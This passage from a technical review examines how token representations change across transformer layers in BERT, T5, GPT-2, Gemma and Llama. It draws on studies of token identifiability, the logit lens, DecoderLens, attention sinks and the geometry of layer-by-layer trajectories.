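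For BERT there is evidence from thousands of positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tried to recover each input token from the hidden states at the same position:

$$\text{recovered token} = \mathrm{NN}\big(g_\ell(x_i^\ell)\big)$$

Here $g_\ell$ is a map trained for layer $\ell$, and NN returns the nearest input vector from the same text. Token identifiability is the share of positions for which NN returns the correct input vector.

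The researchers ran 408 texts (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase dataset through the pre-trained BERT-base. Their input vectors are the vectors that enter the first layer, so they include the position and passage vectors. For each layer, they tried a linear map, a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and no map. They trained the maps on 70% of the texts, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the rest, with ten different splits.

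Without a map, the states stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, and then the recovery rate fell roughly linearly. The linear map, using cosine, still recovered 93% of tokens at layer 12, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. The small network did no better than the linear map when both used cosine. Euclidean distance worked less well (the network recovered 82% at layer 11), so Brunner and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes a token's identity mainly in the vector's direction. Two other datasets gave similar results.

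A linear map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens when tested on layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% at its own layer and an even higher share at most lower layers, so a single linear map can recover nearly all tokens at any depth. Presumably the layer-12 map relies on a part of the vector that survives all twelve layers, while the layer-1 map also uses parts that later layers overwrite.

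A high recovery rate through a learned map is much weaker evidence that vectors stay near their input tokens than plain closeness is. Suppose a text has two tokens, with input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer swaps the two coordinates. Each state is then identical to the other token's input vector, so a search without a map gets both wrong, while a linear map that swaps the coordinates back recovers both. The 93% therefore means that the states still contain information about the input token in a linear form. Only the result without a map bears on Singh's claim, and it shows that closeness weakens after the first third of the layers.

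Even the search without a map is fairly easy to pass, because it covers only the roughly 58 tokens in the same text, whereas BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000. In 768 dimensions, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.036. If a state had a cosine of 0.12 to its own input vector, that vector would almost always be closer to it than any of 57 random vectors, but almost never closer than all of 30,000.

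As a control, Brunner and colleagues also trained maps to recover the tokens one, two and three places to the left and right of each position. These maps did much worse, and their recovery rates fell with both distance and depth. If learned maps could recover any nearby token equally well, recovering the input token would be no evidence that it has a special place in the state.

### How small contributions add up

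Recovery rates don't measure how much of a state comes from its own input. To estimate this, Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution, which compares how sensitive a state is to each input vector:

$$c_{i,j}^\ell = \frac{\lVert \partial x_j^\ell/\partial x_i^0\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial x_j^\ell/\partial x_k^0\rVert}$$

The numerator is the size of the derivative of the state at position $j$ with respect to the input at position $i$. Dividing it by the total gives a share, and position $j$'s own share is $c_{j,j}^\ell$.

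| After layer | Median share of a position's own input | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, BERT mixes its inputs heavily. That seems to contradict the context-mixing ratio of 18.8% per attention block, which suggests that each vector mostly keeps its own content.

Much of the difference comes from accumulation. Modarressi and colleagues combine layers with a method called attention rollout, which writes each layer's shares as a matrix with one row per position and multiplies the matrices together:

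$$R_\ell = A_\ell R_{\ell-1}$$

Suppose that in a text of 58 tokens, every position keeps 81.2% of its own vector at each layer and takes the remaining 18.8% in equal parts from the other 57. Its own input then makes up 81% of its vector after one layer, 29% after six and 9% after twelve, when each of the other tokens contributes 1.6%. A vector can therefore change little at each layer and still depend on the whole text by the end. Brunner and colleagues also found direct evidence that vectors change little between layers, since they could usually match a vector to its counterpart one layer below even without a map.

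The calculation comes close to the measured 10.7% at layer 12 but is far from the 30.6% after the first layer. The two measures add up outside contributions differently. The context-mixing ratio adds the vectors from other positions and then takes the length of the sum, while Hidden Token Attribution takes a size for each token and then adds the sizes. If 57 equal contributions at right angles to each other add up to a vector of length 18.8, each is about 2.5 long and their lengths total 142. The token's own contribution of 81.2 is then 36% of the total instead of 81%. The derivatives in Hidden Token Attribution also include the effects of changed attention weights and of the feed-forward layers, so the close agreement at layer 12 is probably partly luck.

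The same geometry helps explain why a token is still recoverable when its share is only a tenth of the total. Suppose a position's own contribution has length 10.7 and the 57 others have length 1.57 each, all at right angles. The others then combine into a vector only 11.8 long, and the full sum has a cosine of 0.67 with the position's own contribution. A contribution with a small share can therefore still strongly influence the direction of the sum. Consistent with this, the maps failed on fewer positions at each layer than the number where some other token had the larger share. The example does not estimate how close the state is to its input vector, because the layers also turn the position's own contribution.

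Real contributions are also less even than in these examples. Close neighbours contribute the most at every depth, though distant tokens contribute more in later layers than in earlier ones. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger share of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns.

### The training objective affects what a vector keeps

BERT's results may not hold for other encoders, because what a vector retains depends on what the model is trained to predict. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) isolates this effect by comparing models with the same six-layer architecture, trained on the same data for three tasks: translation, predicting the next token and filling in masked tokens. For translation, the study covers only the encoder.

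They estimated the mutual information between each hidden state and its input token, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the token. This is hard to compute for vectors of 512 numbers, so they sorted 5 million states per layer into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster labels instead. Information about the input token fell sharply with depth in the next-token model and much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first but recovered in the top two layers.

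A second test gave very similar curves. Voita and colleagues took 100 fairly common words, mixed 1,000 states of each with 9,000 states of the ten tokens most similar to it, and measured how many of a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. This test doesn't rely on the cluster estimate, so the three patterns are probably real.

The translation encoder is the best comparison for T5's encoder, since in both models only the decoder uses the encoder's final vectors. Voita and colleagues suggest that the translation encoder keeps the input token because its exact identity is useful to the decoder. This explanation of Singh's trace is more plausible than one based on a target that T5's encoder doesn't have. Fine-tuning one encoder on tasks that depend to different degrees on exact wording could test it. Voita and colleagues also found that the translation encoder's states changed less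 with each successive layer, and that frequent tokens changed more than rare ones throughout.

In the masked model, a position can lose information about its input token and later regain it from the context through attention. This is possible even though a layer can't create new information about the input, because that limit applies to all positions together. Voita and colleagues call the two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

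The input token and the target differ at positions where the training procedure inserted a random token. At these positions, information about the inserted token fell with depth, while information about the correct token rose. The upper layers therefore move a vector towards the token that fits the context, which for an ordinary visible word is usually the word it started from. So a walk that ends near its input token may have moved away and come back, which comparing only the first and last vectors would miss.

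BERT has the same masked-token objective, but Brunner and colleagues found no such recovery at the top. One possible reason is that Brunner's input vectors include position. Voita's masked model lost position information with depth, so a state could regain its word and still differ from the full input vector. BERT also has a second training task, judging whether one passage follows another, which uses only the final vector at the marker that opens the text. Brunner and colleagues suspect that this task changes the last layer.

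### Two visible words and a masked one

*Enhancing Continual Learning with Global Prototypes* (Bai, Shang and colleagues, 2022) shows the drift more concretely by listing the ten tokens nearest to BERT-base's hidden states for "prepare" in a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons".

| Layer | Rank of "prepare" | Other tokens in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | prepares, preparing, prepared, preparation, ready, assemble |
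| 6 | 2 | opening marker (ranked first), mask symbol, prepared, prepares, readiness |
| 12 | 10 | opening marker, mask symbol, separator, preparation, readiness, assemble, runoff, ignition |

At layer 12, "prepare" still ranks tenth out of about 30,000 tokens, which is close. Three of the nine tokens ahead of it are special symbols, and without them it would rank seventh. The symbols may rank high because of a component that all the states share. Bai and colleagues suggest that the residual connection partly explains the lasting similarity, but they give only this one example.

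In a more recent example, the vector ends further from its input token. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, followed the word "ashamed" through a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They searched the whole vocabulary for the tokens nearest the word's vector by cosine similarity, which is a harder test than Brunner's search within one text. "Ashamed" was the nearest token up to layer 9 and the second nearest at layer 10. At layers 11 and 12 it had left the top five, and the separator symbol was nearest.

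Conti and colleagues conclude that the deeper states can't be interpreted in terms of the token vectors. But a large component shared across positions could be hiding the token information. In their list for the last layer, the nearest token at many positions is "scenery", a word that doesn't occur in the review, and a shared component would produce this kind of repetition. They didn't subtract the average state, so "ashamed" may still have been detectable once it was removed.

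Fine-tuning probably also matters, because a BERT classifier normally uses only the final vector at the opening marker, so the other final vectors have no target. When Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two classification tasks, matching states across the last layer became much harder by Euclidean distance but only slightly harder by cosine. That test covers a single layer, so it doesn't contradict the larger drift in Conti's example.

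Conti and colleagues also measured how a small change to the input spreads. In each of 500 reviews, they replaced single tokens with the most similar token in the vocabulary and kept the five replacements that changed the input least. The distance between the original and altered hidden states grew with depth, except at the last layer. They compared whole reviews, so this growth includes changes at other positions. It supports the finding that BERT mixes its inputs, but doesn't show how far the replaced token's own vector moved.

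Unlike a visible word's vector, which can end where it started, the vector at a masked position has to move for the model to predict the missing word. Its walk starts from the mask symbol's vector, plus position and passage information, whatever the missing word is. If "prepare" is masked in the balloon sentence, the starting vector is the same as it would be if the missing word were "inflate". Attention has to bring in everything specific to the missing word from other positions, so that the final vector gives that word a high score. If the mask vector and the word's vector have equal length and are at right angles, the state becomes closer to the word's vector only once it contains more of that vector than of the mask's.

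This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that masked positions take in more context in BERT's middle and upper layers. Voita and colleagues plotted the states of "is", "are", "was" and "were" in their masked model, with 15% of the tokens masked as in training. After the first layer, the masked states formed their own cluster, and in higher layers they split up by missing word. They made the plot with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, doesn't reliably preserve distances, so it can't show how far the masked states moved. T5's encoder doesn't have to move its placeholders this way, because the decoder writes the missing text.

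## How decoder vectors leave the input token for the next one

In "Thanks for all the", the vector at the last position starts as the token vector of "the", but the decoder is trained to produce a final vector that scores highly with "fish". With tied embeddings, both token vectors are rows of the same matrix. The walk has to end nearer the row for "fish" than the row for "the", although the residual connection keeps the starting vector in the sum.

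Let $e_t$ be the token vector of the current token, $e_{t+1}$ that of the next one, and $s$ the sum of everything the layers add. Setting the final normalisation aside, the next token outscores the current one when $(e_t+s)\cdot e_{t+1} > (e_t+s)\cdot e_t$, or

$$s\cdot(e_{t+1}-e_t) \;>\; \lVert e_t\rVert^2 - e_t\cdot e_{t+1}$$

If the two token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the right-hand side is 1. An addition that points towards the next token must then be longer than 1. If it also points away from the current token, a length of just over 0.71 is enough. If the addition is at right angles to both tokens, the current token still outscores the next one, even when the vector turns almost 90° from its start. A low cosine with the starting vector therefore doesn't prove that a walk is heading for the next token.

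### The first position in T5's decoder

Singh's example of a decoder walk uses the same fine-tuned T5-small as his encoder example. T5's decoder has no earlier output at its first position, so it starts from the padding token. In the normalised trace, the vector moves away from the padding token and ends near "1", the token the model predicts.

Singh suggests two reasons why a T5 decoder vector can leave its input token: cross-attention brings in vectors from the encoder, and negative self-bias turns self-attention towards other positions. Only cross-attention can explain this trace, because self-attention at the first position covers that position alone, and a softmax over a single score gives a weight of 1 whatever the bias. The starting vector is also the same for every prompt, so everything that makes the model write one label rather than another must reach this position through cross-attention.

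The padding token is also an unusual starting point. It is never the correct output in ordinary T5 training, so training should push its score down. A position mid-sentence, where the current word might well occur again soon, would be a harder test.

### What happens if the decoder gets unfinished encoder vectors

A method by Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, gives an indication of how much the decoder's walk depends on cross-attention. The DecoderLens stops the encoder after layer $i$, applies the encoder's final normalisation and gives the result to the unchanged decoder in place of the usual encoder vectors:

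$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\big)$$

The method was designed to study the encoder, and it doesn't record the decoder's own hidden states. But the decoder's first position starts from the same vector each time, so any change in the first token it writes comes from the encoder vectors. For the question "What is the capital of Colombia?", a Flan-T5 model with 24 encoder layers gave these answers:

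| Encoder layer | Decoder's output |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

When the decoder is given vectors from early encoder layers, it copies the question, so its first walk ends at "What". With vectors from later layers, the walk ends at other words. Cross-attention can therefore move the end of this walk to a quite different word.

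Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5 for the capitals of all 193 UN member states. With normal capitalisation, every model did better when its decoder was given the output of some intermediate encoder layer instead of the last one. With lower-case prompts, the last layer was best. They conclude that the middle of the encoder holds geographical information in a better form than the top. But the decoder also has many layers and may supply the capital itself once it has a usable vector for "Colombia", so the test can't show that the encoder stores the fact.

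The decoder's independent contribution is clearer in a small model trained to find values that make a logical formula true. Even when random noise replaced the encoder's vectors, the decoder wrote variables and values in the correct order. Outputs from the first two encoder layers were no better than chance, but simple formulas were solved correctly from layer 3 onward. In a translation model, the output from layer 4 mistranslated "shopping television channel" as a television channel for sale, and the output from layer 5 corrected this.

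Early encoder layers often gave empty or irrelevant output. In the speech model Whisper, the first seven of 24 layers produced nothing. Langedijk and colleagues warn that features in early layers may differ in form from those the decoder normally receives. An empty output therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing.

### How GPT-style models escape without cross-attention

Decoder-only models have no encoder to supply other vectors. GPT-2 also has no position biases in its attention scores. It adds a learned position vector to each token vector at the input, and Singh expects the position vector's effect to fade after the first layer mixes the positions. He calls it a mystery how such a model overcomes a token's association with itself. He suggests the explanation may be an interplay between the learned matrices and the arrangement of the vectors, or that models sample their output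 instead of always taking the top token. He limits this puzzle to models with tied embeddings.

Sampling can't explain how the vector moves from the input token to the next one, because it happens after the model has computed the final vector. If the input token had the highest probability, sampling would still produce it more often than any other token. Training also computes the loss directly from the probabilities, without sampling.

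The reason for expecting position information to fade is also doubtful. The position vector is added to the same running sum as the token vector, and the residual connection preserves both in the same way. If the token vector is still strong enough in the upper layers to slow the walk toward the next token, the position vector may still be strong enough to guide attention.

That leaves the learned matrices, which can in principle move the vector from the input token to the next one on their own. Suppose "New" is (1, 0), "York" is (0, 1), and the position attends only to itself, so it gets no context from other tokens. A feed-forward neuron with input direction (1, 0) and output vector (−1, 1) has a coefficient of 1 here, so the state becomes (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1), which is the vector for "York".

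An attention head can do the same. If its matrix $W_{VO}$ has (−1, 1) as its first row, the head also produces "York" when the token's attention weight on itself is 100%. One head can add vectors only in a small subspace, so it could do this only roughly for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The feed-forward layer has thousands of neurons and can treat tokens more individually. The puzzle arises only if a token's attention to itself must add more of the same vector, and the architecture doesn't require that.

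The existence of this route does not show that trained models use it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for neurons that act directly on the prediction, classifying each neuron by its output vector's effect on the token scores. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few.

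Across 11 decoders from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers and were most common about 85% of the way through the model. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. As prediction neurons became more common, the KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the model's final one fell steeply. In a smaller test on GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers using several neurons did better than those using one, and some beat the model's own top prediction.

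This supports the feed-forward explanation, but the counts don't show how much each neuron contributed on a given text, or whether the suppressed tokens include the current one. The inequality at the start of this section gives a more direct test. Because $s$ is a sum, $s\cdot(e_{t+1}-e_t)$ splits into one number for each attention block and feed-forward layer, measuring how much it contributed to the next token's lead over the current one. In GPT-2 this split is exact apart from the final normalisation, which also has to be taken into account.

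### Where the shift happens in Gemma

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) measured the input-to-output shift, in which states go from being closest to the current token to being closest to the next one as depth increases. Their main model was Gemma-2-2B, a Google decoder with 26 layers and tied embeddings. They ran 1,000 random sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and applied the logit lens after every layer. For each layer, they counted how often the lens's top five tokens included the current token and how often they included the next one.

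Matches with the current token dominated the lower layers and matches with the next token the upper ones, with the change at around layer 17, about 65% of the way up. A top-five count can hide gradual movement, so Lys and colleagues also measured the cosine with both tokens and the state's projection on the line between them:

$$p = \frac{(x-e_t)\cdot(e_{t+1}-e_t)}{\lVert e_{t+1}-e_t\rVert^2}$$

The projection $p$ is 0 at the current token and 1 at the next one. A value near 0.5 can mean that a state combines the two tokens or that it resembles neither, and only the cosines can separate these cases. For example, if the two token vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a state at right angles to both has $p = 0.5$.

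The table gives examples of individual walks. It lists the top tokens at three positions in "musical chord into the intensities of its", part of a sentence about the Fourier transform.

| Layers | At "musical" | At "chord" | At "intensities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | intensities, myself |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | itself |
| 10 | musical | chords | itself |
| 11–17 | musical | itself | itself |
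| 18–20 | musical | into | itself, of |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | of |
| Actual next token | chord | into | of |

The walk at "chord" is the easiest to follow. The vector reads as "chord" up to layer 9, as the plural at layer 10, as "itself" for the next seven layers, and from layer 18 as "into", the next word in the text. At "musical", the vector reads as its input until layer 20 and then as "instrument", which is a sensible prediction but not the word that follows. A walk therefore ends near the token the model predicts, even when that prediction is wrong, so the rate of matches with the actual next token can never exceed the model's accuracy, even at the top layer.

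"Itself" probably reflects the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens rather than a stage in the model's reasoning about chords. It appears at three of the seven positions in the full excerpt, and "lenker" also appears at several, which is typical of that bias. Other positions in the middle layers give "BoxDecoration", "AddTagHelper" and "ReusableCell", which look like names from computer code. The middle of these walks is therefore best treated as unreadable by this method. The shift at layer 17 is where the next token becomes readable, but the model may have begun to compute it earlier.

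Lys and colleagues found the same general pattern in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, at different depths. The Mistral-7B result is harder to interpret because the model has separate input and output matrices, and they don't say which one they took the next token's vector from. The choice of lens may also affect where the shift appears. With the Jacobian lens, the shift in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the final layer.

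### Does it help to weaken the residual path?

Lys and colleagues regard the leftover input token as interference and tried to reduce it. They trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and 12 layers on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and multiplied the existing vector by a number $\alpha$ before adding the layer's output:

$$x^{\ell+1} = \alpha\,x^\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(x^\ell))$$

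Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the residual connection, which hurt training, so both versions kept $\alpha$ above zero. One weakened the connection at a single fixed layer, and each of the twelve layers was tried. The other used a learned gate to determine during training where to weaken it.

| Test set | Baseline score | Gain with fixed layer | Gain with learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
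| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

The scores appear to be accuracies in per cent, so the gains would be in percentage points. Both versions beat the baseline on all four test sets, but the paper reports no repeated runs, and differences of this size could be partly due to the random start of training.

It is also unclear at which depth weakening the path helps. In the experiments, weakening it at the first layer alone gave a consistent improvement, but the learned gate selected the final layer, which was the second-best fixed choice. According to the conclusion, fixed cuts can help when they come late in the network. None of these depths is near the shift itself, which at 65% of the depth would fall around layer 8 of 12.

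The formula suggests why the first layer might be special. It is the only layer where the stream consists of just the token vector and position information, and so the only one where $\alpha$ acts on the input token specifically. At the last layer, $\alpha$ shrinks the token vector and everything the eleven earlier layers have added to it by the same factor. This leaves the balance between the current token and the context unchanged and mainly gives the last layer's own output more influence, so the gains there are weak evidence that leftover input was the problem.

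### Stages of depth

Lad and colleagues propose that decoders go through four stages. In the first, attention combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. The second builds features of the context but makes little progress towards a prediction. The third starts at about the middle layers and turns those features into candidates for the next token. The last layers sharpen the distribution, or sometimes flatten it where the model was overconfident.

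The main evidence comes from removing single layers or swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy after most such changes, but removing the first layer ruined the output. Lad and colleagues therefore treat the first layer almost as an extension of the embedding. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy. Their results are averages over a million tokens, so individual walks can differ in timing, as those of "musical" and "chord" do in Gemma.

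The midpoint in this account comes earlier than Lys and colleagues' 65%, but the two results are compatible because they come from different models and measure different events. KL divergence falls as soon as the whole distribution starts to resemble the final one, while a top-five match requires one particular token to rank near the top.

Llama 3.1 70B fits the same outline. Csordás and colleagues found that the logit lens's distribution began to approach the final one around the middle of the stack, where the layers' additions also change from partly cancelling the existing vector to reinforcing it. The cancelling is measured against the whole running sum, which contains much besides the token vector, so it doesn't establish that the lower layers remove the current token and the upper layers write the next one.

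Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues may explain why the shift comes so late. They replaced the state at one position and layer with an average state, which erases what is specific to that position, and measured how much the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, erasing any token of the problem affected the answer until about the middle of the stack, but had little effect after that. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but erasure again had little effect in the upper half.

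A position in a decoder therefore supplies information to later positions, mostly in the lower half of the layers, and its final vector predicts the next token. A state that still identifies the current word is better for supplying information. If "chord" became "into" at layer 3, it might be harder for later positions to use the fact that the text had mentioned a chord. A late shift therefore need not be a defect, though this is an interpretation, since the erasure test doesn't vary when the shift happens. This interpretation would also fit the small gains from weakening the residual path.

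More depth doesn't seem to change the pattern much. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The deeper model appears to spread similar work over more layers. They also found no sign that models used later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions and to produce long reasoning, and found that these models also underuse their depth. Measures of effective depth still need better validation, according to the paper.

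### Words split into several tokens

So far, the walk has gone from the current token to the next. But many words consist of several tokens, and for these the vector also represents the whole word along the way. If a tokeniser splits "table" into "ta" and "ble", the vector at the second position starts as "ble", but the model needs "table" to predict what comes after the word.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how this happens in Llama 2 7B. Busigin and Pinter artificially split words that have their own token, so that they could use the whole-word token as a reference. They measured success by the cosine between the state at the last fragment and the state at the whole-word token, both near the top of the stack. "Poor" split into "po" and "or" reached 0.91, while "error" split into "err" and "or" reached only 0.48.

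Pairs like these can separate the effects of attention and the feed-forward layer. "Poor" and "error" have the same last fragment, so any difference in the state there must come from the first fragment through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output from a successful word into a failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final state 53% of the way to the successful word's. In pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the state only 1% of the way, but copying the same layer's feed-forward output moved it 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward layer combines it with information about the last one.

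The vectors from the three most important attention heads hardly resembled the whole word's token vector, with an average cosine of 0.053. The copying experiments are therefore direct evidence that feed-forward layers can move a vector away from its input token, although here the vector moves toward the current word, not the next one.

Failure shows in the predictions. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" led to almost the same predictions as the whole word. Splitting it into "advance" and "d" led to predictions of "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

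The depth depends on how the model represents position. The process took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys so that their scores depend on the distance between tokens. It took 5 to 10 layers in models with learned position vectors at the input, such as GPT-2. In these models, the last fragment kept drawing on the first until layers 5 to 8. That counts somewhat against Singh's expectation that position information fades after the first layer. However, the test used so few tokens that a head might also find the right one by its content.

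When a word is split into several tokens, the state at the last one can move away from its input token early without moving towards the next token. Comparing the state with the vector of the whole word helps avoid confusing the two, but only if the word also has a token of its own. Busigin and Pinter had to leave out words that never occur as a single token, so the mechanism remains untested on the words for which it matters most, including most rare names and technical terms.

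### The first token hardly moves

Walks at the first position of a text are another exception. In many decoders, later positions give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when that token means very little. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In *OrthoRank*, Shin, Oh and Oh (2025) followed the normalised states of this token and others in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

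The sink appears at layer 4 in the first model and layer 2 in the second. After that, the first token's normalised state barely changes direction. In Mistral-7B, the cosine between its states at any two later layers is close to 1. In Llama-2-13B, the layers form groups, with cosines near 1 within a group and about 0.8 between groups. By contrast, the states of an ordinary token, at position 50, are similar in neighbouring layers, but the changes build up until the last state has little in common with the early ones.

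Shin and colleagues link the fixed direction to a few coordinates with enormous values. These values make the vector so long that an ordinary addition can hardly turn it, which is an extreme case of the length argument from pre-norm models. The remaining coordinates could still change a great deal with little effect on the cosine, so the layers may still be computing something at this position.

The other tokens' cosine with the first token drops sharply just after the sink appears, then tends to rise with depth. Shin and colleagues conclude that the other tokens gradually align with the sink. Part of the rise could instead come from the normalisation, because its learned gain differs between layers. Suppose the sink's state points along (1, 0) and another token's state is (1, 10), which gives a cosine of 0.10. If a later layer's gain triples the first coordinate, the sink's direction stays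 the same, but the other token's normalised direction becomes that of (3, 10). The cosine rises to 0.29 even though the token's state hasn't changed. Repeating the measurement on raw traces would separate the effect of the gain from movement in the states themselves.

An experiment by Shin and colleagues gives some practical support to the idea that the angle matters. They updated only a third of the tokens at one layer of Llama-2-13B at a time. Choosing the third most nearly at right angles to the sink gave lower perplexity than choosing at random or taking the third furthest from right angles, at every layer they tested except the last. This shows that the angle helps to identify tokens that still need processing, but it doesn't show that the sink attracts them.

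A vector can drift towards the sink and still move to the next token, because with thousands of coordinates it can gain components in both directions. The drift can still distort an average over positions, so the first token should be left out of such averages. The component along the first token's direction is also worth removing from the other vectors before comparing them with their input and output tokens. The first position is not always an exception, though. Singh's trace of T5's decoder is also from a first position, and there the vector does move from its input token to the predicted one.

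## Measuring the shape of the whole path

A list of nearest tokens describes a walk one layer at a time, and in the middle layers the list is often unreadable. The path as a whole also has a shape, which can be long or short, straight or winding, and the paths of two texts can move closer together or further apart. Measuring these properties requires only the recorded vectors, not a vocabulary. Interpreting the shape is harder, because averaging, projection and the scale of the vectors all affect it.

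### Length, turning angle and convergence

Write $x^\ell$ for the state at one position after layer $\ell$, and $v^\ell = x^{\ell+1}-x^\ell$ for the step that follows. The path length adds up the lengths of the steps, and the turning angle is the angle between one step and the next:

$$\text{length} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\lVert v^\ell\rVert, \qquad \theta^\ell = \arccos\frac{v^{\ell-1}\cdot v^\ell}{\lVert v^{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert v^\ell\rVert}$$

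A path's length depends on the scale of the vectors. In a pre-norm model, where later layers tend to add longer vectors, the last few steps can make up most of the length. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) therefore also uses the length-to-chord ratio, which divides the length by the straight-line distance from start to end. A straight path has a ratio of 1. A path of $n$ equal steps at right angles to each other has a ratio of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 3.5 for 12 layers and 5.3 for 28. A deeper model can thus have a higher ratio without turning more sharply at each step.

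A turning angle of 0° means the path continues straight, and 180° means it reverses. Unrelated directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so independent steps give about 90°. An angle of 60° therefore suggests that the path partly keeps its direction. Di Sipio and colleagues treat angles below 80° in BERT as flat and angles above 100° as sharp. Post-norm models like BERT have a somewhat higher baseline because each normalisation shrinks the existing vector, which undoes part of the last addition. If the additions are unrelated but as long as the vector itself, the expected angle is about 98°.

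A token's path can bend without the space itself being curved, just as a boat steered around a buoy leaves a curved track on flat water. Di Sipio and colleagues, who compare attention to gravity, nevertheless interpret bends in the path as evidence of curved space.

Convergence involves several paths. A common index compares distances within a category of texts with distances to texts outside it:

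$$\mathrm{CI}(\ell) = D_{\text{between}}(\ell) - D_{\text{within}}(\ell)$$

$D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between the states of two texts in the category at layer $\ell$, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance from those states to the states of all other texts. The index's name is slightly misleading, because only a fall in $D_{\text{within}}$ shows convergence in the ordinary sense, and the index can also rise when $D_{\text{between}}$ grows. For example, if $D_{\text{within}}$ stays at 0.5 while $D_{\text{between}}$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the index rises from 0 to 0.5 although the paths in the category are no closer together on average.

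### Three objects that papers call a trajectory

An encoding walk belongs to one position in one text. Many studies record it only at the last position, because a decoder's next prediction comes from there. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) mostly average the states at all positions of a prompt, which gives one path per prompt. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) averages over positions in thousands of texts. Encoding and decoding walks also differ in direction. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls a path up the layers "vertical" and a path along the generated text, at any fixed layer, "horizontal".

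Averaging several walks can produce a path with a different shape. Suppose two walks go from (0, 0) to (2, 0), one through (1, 1) and the other through (1, −1). Each has a length of 2.83 and a turning angle of 90°, but their average goes straight through (1, 0) and has a length of 2. An averaged path is never longer than the average length of the original paths, and it can be much straighter. Turning angles from different kinds of trajectory, such as averaged and individual ones, therefore can't be compared directly.

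### A shared path with a linear drift

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded raw traces at the last position in a GPT-2 model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks and typically used 3,000 to 14,000 of them. The walks from different chunks clustered tightly around a common path.

To find out how many dimensions are needed to describe the bundle, Sarfati and colleagues computed the directions along which the states spread most at each layer and kept only the strongest. With 256 directions, the resulting output's KL divergence from the model's true output was about 10% of the divergence between outputs for unrelated texts. They call the path low-dimensional, though 256 directions is a quarter of the full width and far more than any plot can show. The directions also turn gradually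 from layer to layer, so no fixed set of 256 would work for the whole stack.

Their model predicts a later state from an earlier one by a linear map plus noise. With the vectors written as columns,

$$x^{t+\tau} = R_{t+\tau}\,\Lambda\,R_t^\top\,x^t + w$$

The columns of $R_t$ are the main directions of the cloud of states at layer $t$. The map expresses the state in these directions, stretches each coordinate by $\Lambda$ to match the spread at the later layer, then places the result along the later layer's directions. The remainder $w$ behaved like Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $0.64\,e^{0.18(t+\tau)}$ per coordinate. This variance grows by about 20% per layer.

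Sarfati and colleagues stress that the real walks are deterministic. The noise stands for everything that the linear map misses, including most of what distinguishes one text from another.

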